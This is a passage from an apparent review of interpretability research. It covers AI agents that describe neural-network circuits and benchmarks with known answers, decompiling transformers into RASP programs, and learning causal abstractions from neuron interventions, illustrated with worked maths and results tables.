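Memory alone can't explain the performance of the agent or the single-pass baseline. Both scores fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. If Claude had relied only on memory, they should have stayed the same even at $\alpha = 1$, where nothing of the original remains.

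Below 0.7, the scores barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to "Mary", and shuffling moves that 90% to a random word. At $\alpha = 0.6$, "Mary" gets 36% and the random word gets 54%. A single prompt would be misleading, but across ten prompts the random word keeps changing while the right name always gets a fairly large share of the attention. Claude might have recovered the pattern this way, or it might have supplied the missing information from memory.

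### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They made two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One swaps the weights that determine where the head looks (KQ, for key and query), and the other swaps the weights that determine what it writes (OV, for output and value). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

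$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the predictions before and after the swap are identical. For example, if the two divergences are 0.04 and 0.16, the distance is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. A silhouette score then measures how well these distances separate the groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
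|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colour of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The automatic groups are better than random ones but, on most circuits, clearly worse than the published ones. Again, the agent does not consistently beat the single pass. Scores vary a lot between runs, and the best run on acronyms reached 0.30, well above the published groups' score. Researchers could therefore use the measure to choose the best of several runs.

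The measure tests the groups but not their descriptions. A group of interchangeable heads would get the same score whether it was described as copying names or detecting commas. The measure may also underrate some good groups, since heads in different layers receive different inputs and might not be interchangeable even if they do the same job.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of memorised answers by testing agents on networks whose algorithms people had chosen in advance. The algorithms are programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. One program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the program computes

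$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_i = \text{x}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j$$

An MLP layer can compute $m_i$, because $m_i$ depends only on the token at position $i$. An attention head can compute $r_i$ by attending equally to every position so far and averaging the values there.

A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformers, so each component's role is known, but the resulting weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench is a collection of test networks with known circuits and realistic weights, made by training new transformers to match the compiled ones. The training uses interchange interventions to make each chosen component play its intended role, and penalises any contribution from the other components.

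Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 of these circuits by writing the correct role for each of the 163 components. The circuits are small, with about two components on average and ten at most. Each component also has one of five tags. An MLP layer can be an indicator (it detects a property), a mapper (it transforms a value) or a combiner (it merges several signals). An attention head can be an aggregator (it summarises many positions) or a router (it moves information from one position to another).

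The HYVE agent works on one component at a time. In the fraction task, it found that the MLP layer's outputs for "x" differed from those for other tokens by about 2.65, while the outputs for the other tokens differed from one another by less than 0.1. It proposed that the layer detects "x", then tested this by replacing the layer's output for "x" with its output for "c". The model's answer shifted about 97% of the way to the one expected for "c".

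If a test refutes a hypothesis, HYVE can try again, up to a total of three hypotheses per component. It then chooses a tag, writes a one-sentence description and infers the overall task. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Model | Correct tags | Description score | Correct tasks | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
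| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models scored each description 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, and the lower score counted. Their scores agreed well with those of human judges.

The tag results are less impressive than they look, because most of the MLP layers are mappers and most of the heads are aggregators. Tagging every MLP layer as a mapper and every head as an aggregator would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. The description scores are more informative, and even the best model's descriptions are on average only slightly better than partly correct.

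Task accuracy is weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent also sees example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave the same problems to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. Across 31 tasks, Claude Code identified the task as often as HYVE did (77%), but it intervened on the network in only 15. In four of the 31, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

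### Writing a good test and running it

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components by hand to see where HYVE goes wrong. With each of the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. Most of the problems arose later, when the agent tested its hypotheses.

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but only about half of its code ran. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests averaged 1.24 and often checked only part of the hypothesis. Common coding errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape and miscounted token positions. Khan and colleagues suggest that better software tools could fix many of them.

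A weak test is a more fundamental problem. In the fraction task, the attention head should attend equally to every position so far, but HYVE described it as attending mostly to "x". For the input "c, x, a", equal attention gives the correct fraction, 1/3. If the head gave 80% of its attention to "x", averaging the same signals would give 0.8. The agent planned to test its hypothesis by disabling the head and checking whether the answers got worse. They would get worse whether the head attends equally or mostly to "x", so the test can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

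The finding that hypotheses are rarely the problem needs some qualification, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. The human judges also agreed only moderately on the quality of the tests. A separate experiment gives better evidence that testing helps. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude's description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.53. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, which would make sense if many of its tests never ran.

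### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, using a circuit from an earlier study of sums of three numbers, $A + B + C$. They gave HYVE ten components. Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token, and one is an MLP layer that the model needs for full accuracy. The other four are distractors. The logit lens decodes their outputs to the right answer, but disabling any one of them makes almost no difference.

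The published study had not described each component's role, so Khan and colleagues worked the roles out with their own interventions. Three people then judged HYVE's descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the small networks but did worst here, often because it treated a component whose output pointed to the answer as a cause of that answer. One circuit isn't enough for a firm ranking, but the reversal suggests that results on small, tidy circuits may not carry over to ordinary language models.

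HYVE's work on one head shows why revising a hypothesis can matter. Using Claude, HYVE first proposed that head 16.1 is a main carrier of $C$, so disabling it should cause many errors. Disabling it caused none, which on its own would have suggested that the head does nothing. HYVE then proposed that the head is a backup, and tested this by disabling it together with two other heads that carry $C$. This lowered accuracy more than disabling only those two.

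### Newer agents

More capable models have come out since the two circuit studies. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on a narrower task. The agent is given a concept, such as "Portuguese text", and has to find which of 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B best represents it. It writes test texts and sees how strongly each feature responds to them.

Kimi K3 was the best agent at choosing features that respond only to a given concept. Across 20 concepts, it scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. The gap was much larger when the researchers amplified each feature to test whether the model's output moved towards the concept. Grok 4.6, the best agent on this test, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection meant for this kind of steering, which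 may explain part of the gap.

The agents often designed good comparisons. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature, it correctly rejected one that responded to sentences about cats but also to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". But agents also misread their results. In one run, when looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends less on how much an agent searches than on whether it designs informative comparisons and reads the results correctly.

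Some systems also choose their own hypotheses about a behaviour instead of starting from a given component. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that draws on a database of 13,000 studies and 32 standard methods. People set the goal. In one project, run with Claude Opus 4.7, the agents studied how models separate facts from other people's beliefs. For example, if a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes, but "New Jersey" when asked where the final is.

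Mechanist proposed that two competing computations handle these questions, and ranked the heads in Pythia-1B by their importance to each. Disabling one head cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on questions about the facts at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. This is good evidence that the two kinds of question depend on different heads. It doesn't show what the heads carry, which could be the believed city, the name of the believer or a signal for which answer to give.

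### From roles to variables

HYVE and the agent by Haklay and colleagues both describe each component's role, such as "carries $B$ to the last token". Some of these descriptions are close to causal variables. For example, $B$ can be any whole number from 0 to 100, and researchers can test whether a head carries it by patching in that head's activation from a prompt with a different $B$.

Khan and colleagues ran such tests for all three numbers while working out the correct roles. When they patched the main head for $A$, Llama's answer changed to the sum with the new $A$ in 98% of cases. The equivalent figures were 48% for $B$ and only 2% for $C$. At least three heads can carry $C$, so a causal variable for $C$ would have to be aligned with all of them together. HYVE describes one component at a time and doesn't specify such an alignment. Haklay and colleagues' agent groups components but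 doesn't run experiments on the groups.

The descriptions also leave out how the model adds the numbers. They are consistent with computing $A + B$ first, computing $B + C$ first, or adding all three at once. The MLP in layer 20 might show which is right, since disabling it lowers accuracy from 100% to 74%. But when Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to its output, they found no clear sign of $A + B$, $A + C$, $B + C$ or the final answer. They therefore described the layer as a "latent arithmetic feature builder". An agent that gave the same description would be marked correct, although the description specifies no range of values and no rule, so it can't be used to predict the result of an interchange intervention.

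For the 84 small circuits, Khan and colleagues already had everything such a prediction requires. Each RASP program specifies the variables and the rules that compute them, and InterpBench records which component carries each variable. But they asked HYVE only for a tag and a sentence. If an agent also submitted its own variables, rules and alignment of variables to components, researchers could score them with interchange interventions on the network, without a language model to judge the wording.

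## Can a high-level model be extracted or learned without a human proposal?

Tracr compiled the small circuits used to test HYVE from known RASP programs. Doing the reverse, extracting a program from an ordinarily trained network, would give researchers variables and rules that nobody had to propose. Another approach is to record how a network's neurons affect one another and learn a small set of variables that accounts for the measurements.

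### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, begin with an exact translation of a small transformer into D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position, *token* is a list with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and *pos* does the same for the position. The program builds further variables with four operations:

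- *select* scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one.
- *aggregate* uses those scores to average a variable over the positions so far.
- *element-wise operation* applies a function separately at each position, as an MLP layer does.
- *project* converts a variable into scores for the next token.

If $q$ and $k$ are the variables to compare and $w$ is the variable to average, the first two operations are

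$$\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^{\top} A\,k(s), \qquad v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{is}\, w(s)$$

where $A$ is a matrix that belongs to the program, and the weights $a_{is}$ come from turning the scores $\alpha(i,s)$ into positive numbers that add up to 1.

The translation is exact because an attention head only multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix. Let $E$ and $P$ be the matrices that turn tokens and positions into vectors, and $V$ the matrix of a head in the first layer. The head's output is then

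$$V\sum_{s} a_{is}\big(E\,\text{token}(s) + P\,\text{pos}(s)\big) = VE\sum_{s} a_{is}\,\text{token}(s) + VP\sum_{s} a_{is}\,\text{pos}(s)$$

The two sums on the right become variables in the program. The first gives the share of the head's attention that goes to each token in the vocabulary. A person can read it without knowing what the network's hidden dimensions mean.

Normalisation complicates this, because its divisor changes with the input. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a learned constant, and the translation is exact only if the replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

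The program grows very quickly with depth. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because every head adds its own version of each variable and the MLP layer then doubles the total. Over four layers, the count goes from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a *select* line for every pair of variables it might compare. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads needs 2,000 × 2,000 of these lines, for a total of 16 million. The full four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines.

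### Pruning the program

Most of these lines don't affect the answer. Huang and colleagues remove them by intervention, using a trainable mask of the kind used in some circuit discovery algorithms, and replace each removed input with a learned constant.

The method prunes in stages, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. It first prunes connections between whole components, then expands what is left into separate paths and prunes those, and finally prunes the pairs of variables that each head compares. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced the 16-million-line program to three lines. It also reduced the 56-line program of a one-layer network trained on the same task to three lines.

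The last step replaces learned matrices and functions with ready-made ones, called primitives, from a library. One primitive matches a token with an identical token, another picks the previous position, and a third keeps only the largest entry in a list. If nothing in the library works, the method simplifies the matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

An extraction counts as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The program agrees on an input only if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training, which is stricter than matching 90% of individual predictions.

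### A program for nested brackets

One network learned strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, where "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one. After each letter, the network has to predict which of "a", "b" or the end of the string may come next. The network's program has four lines.

| Line | Program | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | averages all tokens so far with equal weight, giving the fractions that are "a", "b" and the start marker |
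| 2 | `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` | turns the three fractions into a score for each possible continuation |
| 3 | `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` | passes each score to the matching output without changing it |
| 4 | `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` | allows every continuation with a positive score |

Line 2 does the real work. If $f_a$, $f_b$ and $f_0$ are the fractions of "a", "b" and the start marker, it allows another "a" only when

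$$f_a - f_b < 4 f_0$$

It allows "b" when $f_a > f_b$, and the end of the string when the two are equal. The start marker appears exactly once, so its fraction determines the string's length. After "aab", there are four tokens including the marker, so the fractions are 2/4 for "a", 1/4 for "b" and 1/4 for the marker. The difference between the first two is 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so another bracket may open. After "aaaa", the difference is 4/5, which is not less than 4 × 1/5, so only "b" may follow.

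In causal-model terms, $(f_a - f_b)/f_0$ is the current depth, a variable with values from 0 to 4. But the program doesn't contain that variable or the inequality. No primitive matched line 2, so that line remained a learned function, and the researchers worked out its rule from what it did to 11 sample inputs.

Other programs needed less interpretation. In the program for a network that copies a string with no repeated tokens, every operation came from the library. The program labels each position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and copies the token at that position. If the string is "14 23 6" and the network has just written 23, it finds the position labeled 23 and writes the 6 found there. Researchers had already predicted this mechanism, but nobody gave it to the method as a hypothesis for this network.

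Some results were less predictable. The networks for brackets nested at most two and at most twelve deep don't weight "a" and "b" equally when they average, so their programs are more complicated versions of the four-line one. Two networks that both copy strings with no repeated pair of tokens use different programs.

### When extraction works

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best.

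| Tasks | Networks that generalise | Programs extracted | Networks that don't | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This pattern was expected, because earlier theoretical work had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. A network using tricks that work only for short inputs may have no short program to extract. Such networks failed the first test because replacing the changing divisor in normalisation with a constant altered their predictions too much. Even with ordinary normalisation, most of them needed a large share of their connections.

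One possible explanation is that the program had to reproduce erratic behaviour on long inputs. The researchers therefore took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. Extraction then worked for three of the six, but agreement stayed close to zero for the other three. At least some networks therefore solve a task by a method that doesn't simplify, even on inputs they get right.

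Huang and colleagues regard these failures as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in their method. That is reasonable for networks that don't generalise, but five networks for formal languages did generalise and still couldn't be translated, all because of normalisation. Theory suggests that no suitable program exists for one of the five. The failure for brackets nested at most three deep is harder to attribute to the network, since the networks for depths two, four and twelve all had short programs. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that a network has no simple algorithm.

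Retraining with different random seeds also produced exceptions. None of ten networks generalised on a task that interleaves three strings and asks for the more common bit in each, but two could be translated. All ten generalised on a copying task with no repeated pairs, but only seven could be translated.

The same experiment shows an advantage of programs over circuits. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different pruned graphs but only one program. A program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step, so it can reveal that two different-looking circuits do the same thing. It also applies to strings of any length the network accepts, while a circuit with separate nodes for each position applies to only one length.

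### Changing the network to make code easier to extract

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead redesigned the transformer to make its algorithm easier to read. It drew on Transformer Programs (2023) and MIPS (2024). Transformer Programs are transformers with restrictions that let researchers convert them directly into code after training. MIPS extracts code from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a stored state. MIPS approximates that state with whole numbers, then searches for formulas that connect them. Other researchers had tried to recover RASP programs from networks made by Tracr, but Tracr builds those networks to mirror a program.

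In Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer, each component appends a new number to a list instead of adding its output to a shared running total, so earlier results remain separate. Training gradually makes each component's selections discrete, until each attention head copies one number from one position and each small MLP reads a fixed set of numbers from the list, usually two, and outputs one.

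The researchers then extract the program in three stages:

1. They test whether each attention head follows one of two patterns. It may always look a fixed number of positions back, or it may find the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and use symbolic regression, an automatic search over formulas, to find an expression such as $2u_1 + u_2$.
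3. They start from the output and replace each number with the rule that produced it, until only the input tokens remain.

One task was to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. A program for this must fetch the previous bit $y$ and combine it with the current bit $x$, for instance as $(x-y)^2$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The method recovered a correct program that compares the bits arithmetically.

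The Discrete Transformer did about as well as MIPS on tasks that both methods can handle. It can also extract programs whose intermediate values are continuous, which MIPS has to approximate with whole numbers. Some attention heads matched neither pattern, but Zhang and colleagues found that these had negligible or redundant effects and didn't change the final program.

They also found that changing the restrictions on the network can lead to a different but equivalent program. This is useful for someone who wants code in a particular style, but it is a problem for explaining existing networks, because a network's design partly determines which algorithm it learns. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data as a Discrete Transformer may use a different algorithm from the one in the extracted program.

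### Learning variables from measurements

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* looks for groups of neurons that share causes and effects, rather than for programs. Suppose neurons $X_1$ and $X_2$ each influence both $X_3$ and $X_4$. These four direct connections could instead all pass through one hidden quantity $Z$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ would determine $Z$, and $Z$ would determine $X_3$ and $X_4$.

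The connections form a matrix $A$, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$. In this case, it is the product of a single column and a single row:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The column lists the neurons that influence $Z$, and the row lists the neurons that $Z$ influences. With four neurons, adding $Z$ doesn't reduce the number of connections, since $Z$ also has four. But if ten neurons each influenced the same ten others, one hidden variable would replace 100 connections with 20.

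Larger networks need several hidden variables, which the researchers call factors. If $Q_{ik}=1$ when neuron $i$ feeds factor $k$, and $R_{jk}=1$ when factor $k$ drives neuron $j$, then

$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m} \big(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\big)$$

In words, neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$ if at least one of the $m$ factors connects them. A graph in which every edge runs between a neuron and a factor is called a factor graph.

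The pattern of connections alone doesn't show that a factor exists, because the effects also have to pass through the factor. If $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$ and $X_4 = X_1 - X_2$, the matrix is the same as before, but no single weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines both $X_3$ and $X_4$.

### Why the factors form a causal abstraction

If the effects do pass through the factors, a model with only the factors as variables is a causal abstraction of the network. To see how this works, let $Z_1 = X_1 + X_2$, $X_3 = 2Z_1$ and $X_4 = Z_1 + 1$, and let a second factor be $Z_2 = X_3 + X_4$. Substituting the middle neurons gives a rule that mentions only factors:

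$$Z_2 = 2Z_1 + (Z_1 + 1) = 3Z_1 + 1$$

If $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 3$, then $Z_1 = 5$ and $Z_2 = 16$. If $X_3$ is then forced to 0 in the network, $X_4$ is still 6, so $Z_2$ becomes 6. In the high-level model, the matching intervention replaces the contribution of $X_3$ with 0, which changes the rule to $Z_2 = Z_1 + 1$ and also gives 6. The researchers prove that the two calculations always agree, for any set of neurons forced to constant values and any distribution of inputs.

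Most tests of causal models set a high-level variable to a new value, such as changing State from Texas to California. Forcing one neuron instead usually changes only part of a factor's rule. The factor becomes constant only if the intervention fixes everything that feeds it.

The proof assumes that the factors are known. In practice an algorithm has to learn them, so the researchers also prove a weaker result for learned factors. As long as the learned rules don't amplify small changes without limit, the mismatch between the two levels has an upper bound that falls as the algorithm gets better at predicting the neurons' activations.

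### Anchors

The same connections could often be split among factors in several ways. To rule this out, the researchers assume that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds no other factor (an in-anchor) and at least one neuron that no other factor drives (an out-anchor). The idea comes from topic modelling, where an anchor word appears in only one topic.

Suppose $Z_1$ drives $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, while $Z_2$ drives $Y_2$ and $Y_3$. Three neurons feed these factors:

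| Neuron | Factors it feeds | Neurons it influences |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $Z_1$ | $Y_1$, $Y_2$ |
| $X_2$ | $Z_2$ | $Y_2$, $Y_3$ |
| $X_3$ | $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | $Y_1$, $Y_2$, $Y_3$ |

An algorithm given only the last column can still recover the middle one. The influences of $X_1$ and $X_2$ don't contain any smaller set from the table, so these neurons must be in-anchors, and the influences of each are exactly what its factor drives. The influences of $X_3$ are the other two sets combined. The same reasoning applied to the columns of $A$ finds the out-anchors. Nobody has to know in advance which neurons are anchors. The researchers prove that if anchors exist, the factors' connections are unique, apart from the order in which the factors are listed.

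Earlier methods usually assumed that each neuron belongs to only one high-level variable. The anchor assumption is weaker because it allows most neurons to serve several factors. Some methods for learning abstractions also need data from the high-level model, so someone must have already proposed that model.

Anchors determine what each factor connects to but not what its values mean. If $Z_1$ is 5 and a neuron computes $2Z_1$, the neuron's value is 10, but it would also be 10 if the factor were 50 and the neuron divided it by 5. When the rules leading into the factors, or the rules leading out of them, are linear, a learned factor can differ from the true one only in scale, sign and offset. Without that restriction, any one-to-one relabelling is possible, so a learned factor for the state a city is in could assign 7.3 to Texas and −2 to California, or the reverse.

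### Simulations

The algorithm learns to predict each neuron's activation through a few factors. For each neuron-factor pair, it determines whether the neuron feeds into the factor, the factor drives the neuron, or neither. Further constraints rule out loops, limit the number of connections and require anchors.

The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, all built to have anchors. In the settings with some linear rules, the correlation between learned and true factors averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, mixing the factors at random gave correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 in a subset of these settings. The algorithm therefore partly separates the factors but falls short of the perfect recovery that the theory allows. When all the rules were nonlinear, the correlation was 0.63, although a measure that allows for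 nonlinear relabelling gave 0.70 to 0.79.

Interventions were not essential in these simulations. In one linear setting with 64 variables, training only on data without interventions gave a correlation of 0.83, about the same as training with them.

### A network that checks divisibility by 6

To test on real networks, the researchers trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each had 96 neurons in three hidden layers and was almost always right. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3, so the networks might have factors for these steps.

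They recorded all 96 activations on ordinary inputs, and again while forcing one neuron at a time to a value it had taken on another input. They then compared the three factors the algorithm learned with concepts they had chosen themselves. The table gives the best match for each concept, averaged over the five networks, using both ordinary correlation and the measure that allows for nonlinear relabelling.

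| Concept | Correlation | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant to the task) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The first row is good evidence that one factor tracks whether the number is even. The other rows are weaker evidence than they look because the concepts overlap. Divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.45, so a factor that tracked only evenness, with a correlation of 0.80, would correlate at about 0.36 with divisibility by 6, close to the 0.37 in the table. On the nonlinear measure, divisibility by 6 scores higher than evenness alone would explain, but it is also the network's answer, so finding it reveals little about the intermediate steps. A factor that tracked the answer would also score about 0.35 for divisibility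 by 3, close to the 0.32 observed.

The results therefore show no clear sign of a separate check for divisibility by 3. The algorithm may have missed it, or the networks may use another method that works for numbers below one million. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* acknowledges this ambiguity, which makes any such test hard to interpret when the network's real method is unknown.

The assumptions also may not fit these networks well, because every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring layers, would reproduce that wiring exactly and satisfy the anchor assumption. But each factor would have to summarise a whole layer of 32 neurons in a single number, which is unlikely to predict the next layer well. The proof that the connections are unique therefore helps little here. A useful answer depends on the algorithm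 finding a sparser pattern among the influences that matter most.

### How much people still contribute

| | D-RASP programs | Learned factors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 4 layers, 4 heads per layer, 256 dimensions | 96 neurons in 3 layers |
| Main assumptions | constant normalisation works, and a short program exists | effects pass through a few factors, and each factor has anchors |
| Chosen by people beforehand | the task, the primitives, the 90% threshold | the task, the number of factors, the form of the rules |
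| Where the names come from | partly from tokens, positions and primitives, otherwise from people | entirely from people |
| Main test of the result | agreement with the network's predictions | correlation with concepts that people suggest |

Both methods are far from working on language models. The full translation of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 200 quadrillion variables by the same arithmetic that gives 20,000 for four layers of four heads. Staged pruning avoids writing them all out only if it can discard nearly all of them early. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, though one might describe how the model does a particular task. The researchers working on learned factors say larger networks will need better optimisation methods.

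The library of primitives supplied only 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the extracted programs. The rest remained as learned matrices or functions for a person to inspect. Someone who works out what one of them does can add it to the library, so the library can cover more operations over time, but only those that people already understand.

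A more important human choice is to express variables in terms of tokens and positions. This works well for brackets and sorting because the algorithm operates on the tokens themselves. A variable such as the fraction of tokens that are "a" needs no further explanation. But a variable such as the state a city is in has no ready-made description in these terms unless its values happen to be tokens.

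The anchor assumption is a different kind of prior choice. It determines which divisions into factors the algorithm may return, without suggesting what any variable means. If a network's real variables had no anchors, the algorithm would still look for factors with anchors. The user must also supply the number of factors, and the researchers don't yet know what happens if that number is wrong.

Naming a learned factor still requires a hypothesis. The researchers could recognise evenness because they knew to look for it, but for protein folding they would have no list of concepts to compare with the factors. An unnamed factor could still be useful, because an experiment can change its value and check whether the network's output changes as the learned rules predict. The researchers leave such experiments to future work. The evidence for D-RASP is stronger because each line of the program starts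 as a known path through the network, and pruning tests which paths matter. But after adding the primitives, the method checks only whether the program's final predictions still agree with the network's. It doesn't test whether changing a variable such as bracket depth has the same effect in both.

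## Can the failures of a rough hypothesis point to a better one?

Methods that extract a whole causal model have so far worked only on small networks. A less ambitious approach starts with a rough hypothesis and uses its failures to improve it. An IIA score doesn't help much with this, because it averages over all the swaps and doesn't show which ones failed.

A hypothesis with an IIA of 70% might be right for every swap in which both inputs come from a particular 84% of the inputs, and wrong for every other swap, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The next step would then be to find out what distinguishes the other 16%. Or the failures might be scattered across all the inputs, which would suggest that the whole hypothesis is wrong or that the search chose a poor location. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask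 whether a hypothesis with such a score is mostly right or completely misleading. The same question remains open for the carry in Llama, where the score was 65%.

A circuit can also have high faithfulness scores when it combines two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a single circuit found on a mixture of arithmetic and another task. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the other task, at least as high as for circuits found on each task alone. But those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks, and 98% of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of them.

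### Groups of inputs where a hypothesis holds

Researchers have looked for structure in a hypothesis's failures since the first interchange interventions. In their 2020 study of negation, Geiger and colleagues looked for groups of sentence pairs within which every swap worked. The largest group contained only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the test set (such as "pugs" in a pair with "dogs"), so the hypothesis held for a related set of words rather than a random sample.

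In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues turned the search for such groups into a graph problem. They linked two examples if swapping worked in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every pair was linked. They also required at least one swap in the group to change the predicted answer. Otherwise, a group could pass because no swap in it was supposed to change anything.

Pîslar and colleagues consider this search too rigid because a single failed swap breaks up a group. They instead allow some failures and let different hypotheses cover different inputs.

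### Combining several simple models

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, $X + Y + Z$, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They wrote a separate causal model for each quantity a layer might carry: one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the total. They then used DAS to look for each quantity at every layer.

In the first four layers, the network still held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, though $X + Y$ fitted better than the other two. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that $X + Y$ fitted better because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at $Y$ it can use $X$ but not $Z$. The model with only the total scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial because it does not specify the order of the additions.

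A combined model uses different variables for different inputs. For example, it might compute $X + Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, compute $Y + Z$ first when $X$ is 4, 5 or 6, and use the trivial model otherwise. Pîslar and colleagues define a combined model's strength as the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial models, which is 60% in this example. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but zero strength, so accuracy and strength trade off.

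Their algorithm assigns the inputs as follows:

1. For each candidate model, score every pair of inputs 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether swapping works in both directions, one or neither.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they connect to the others, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs and repeat with the rest.
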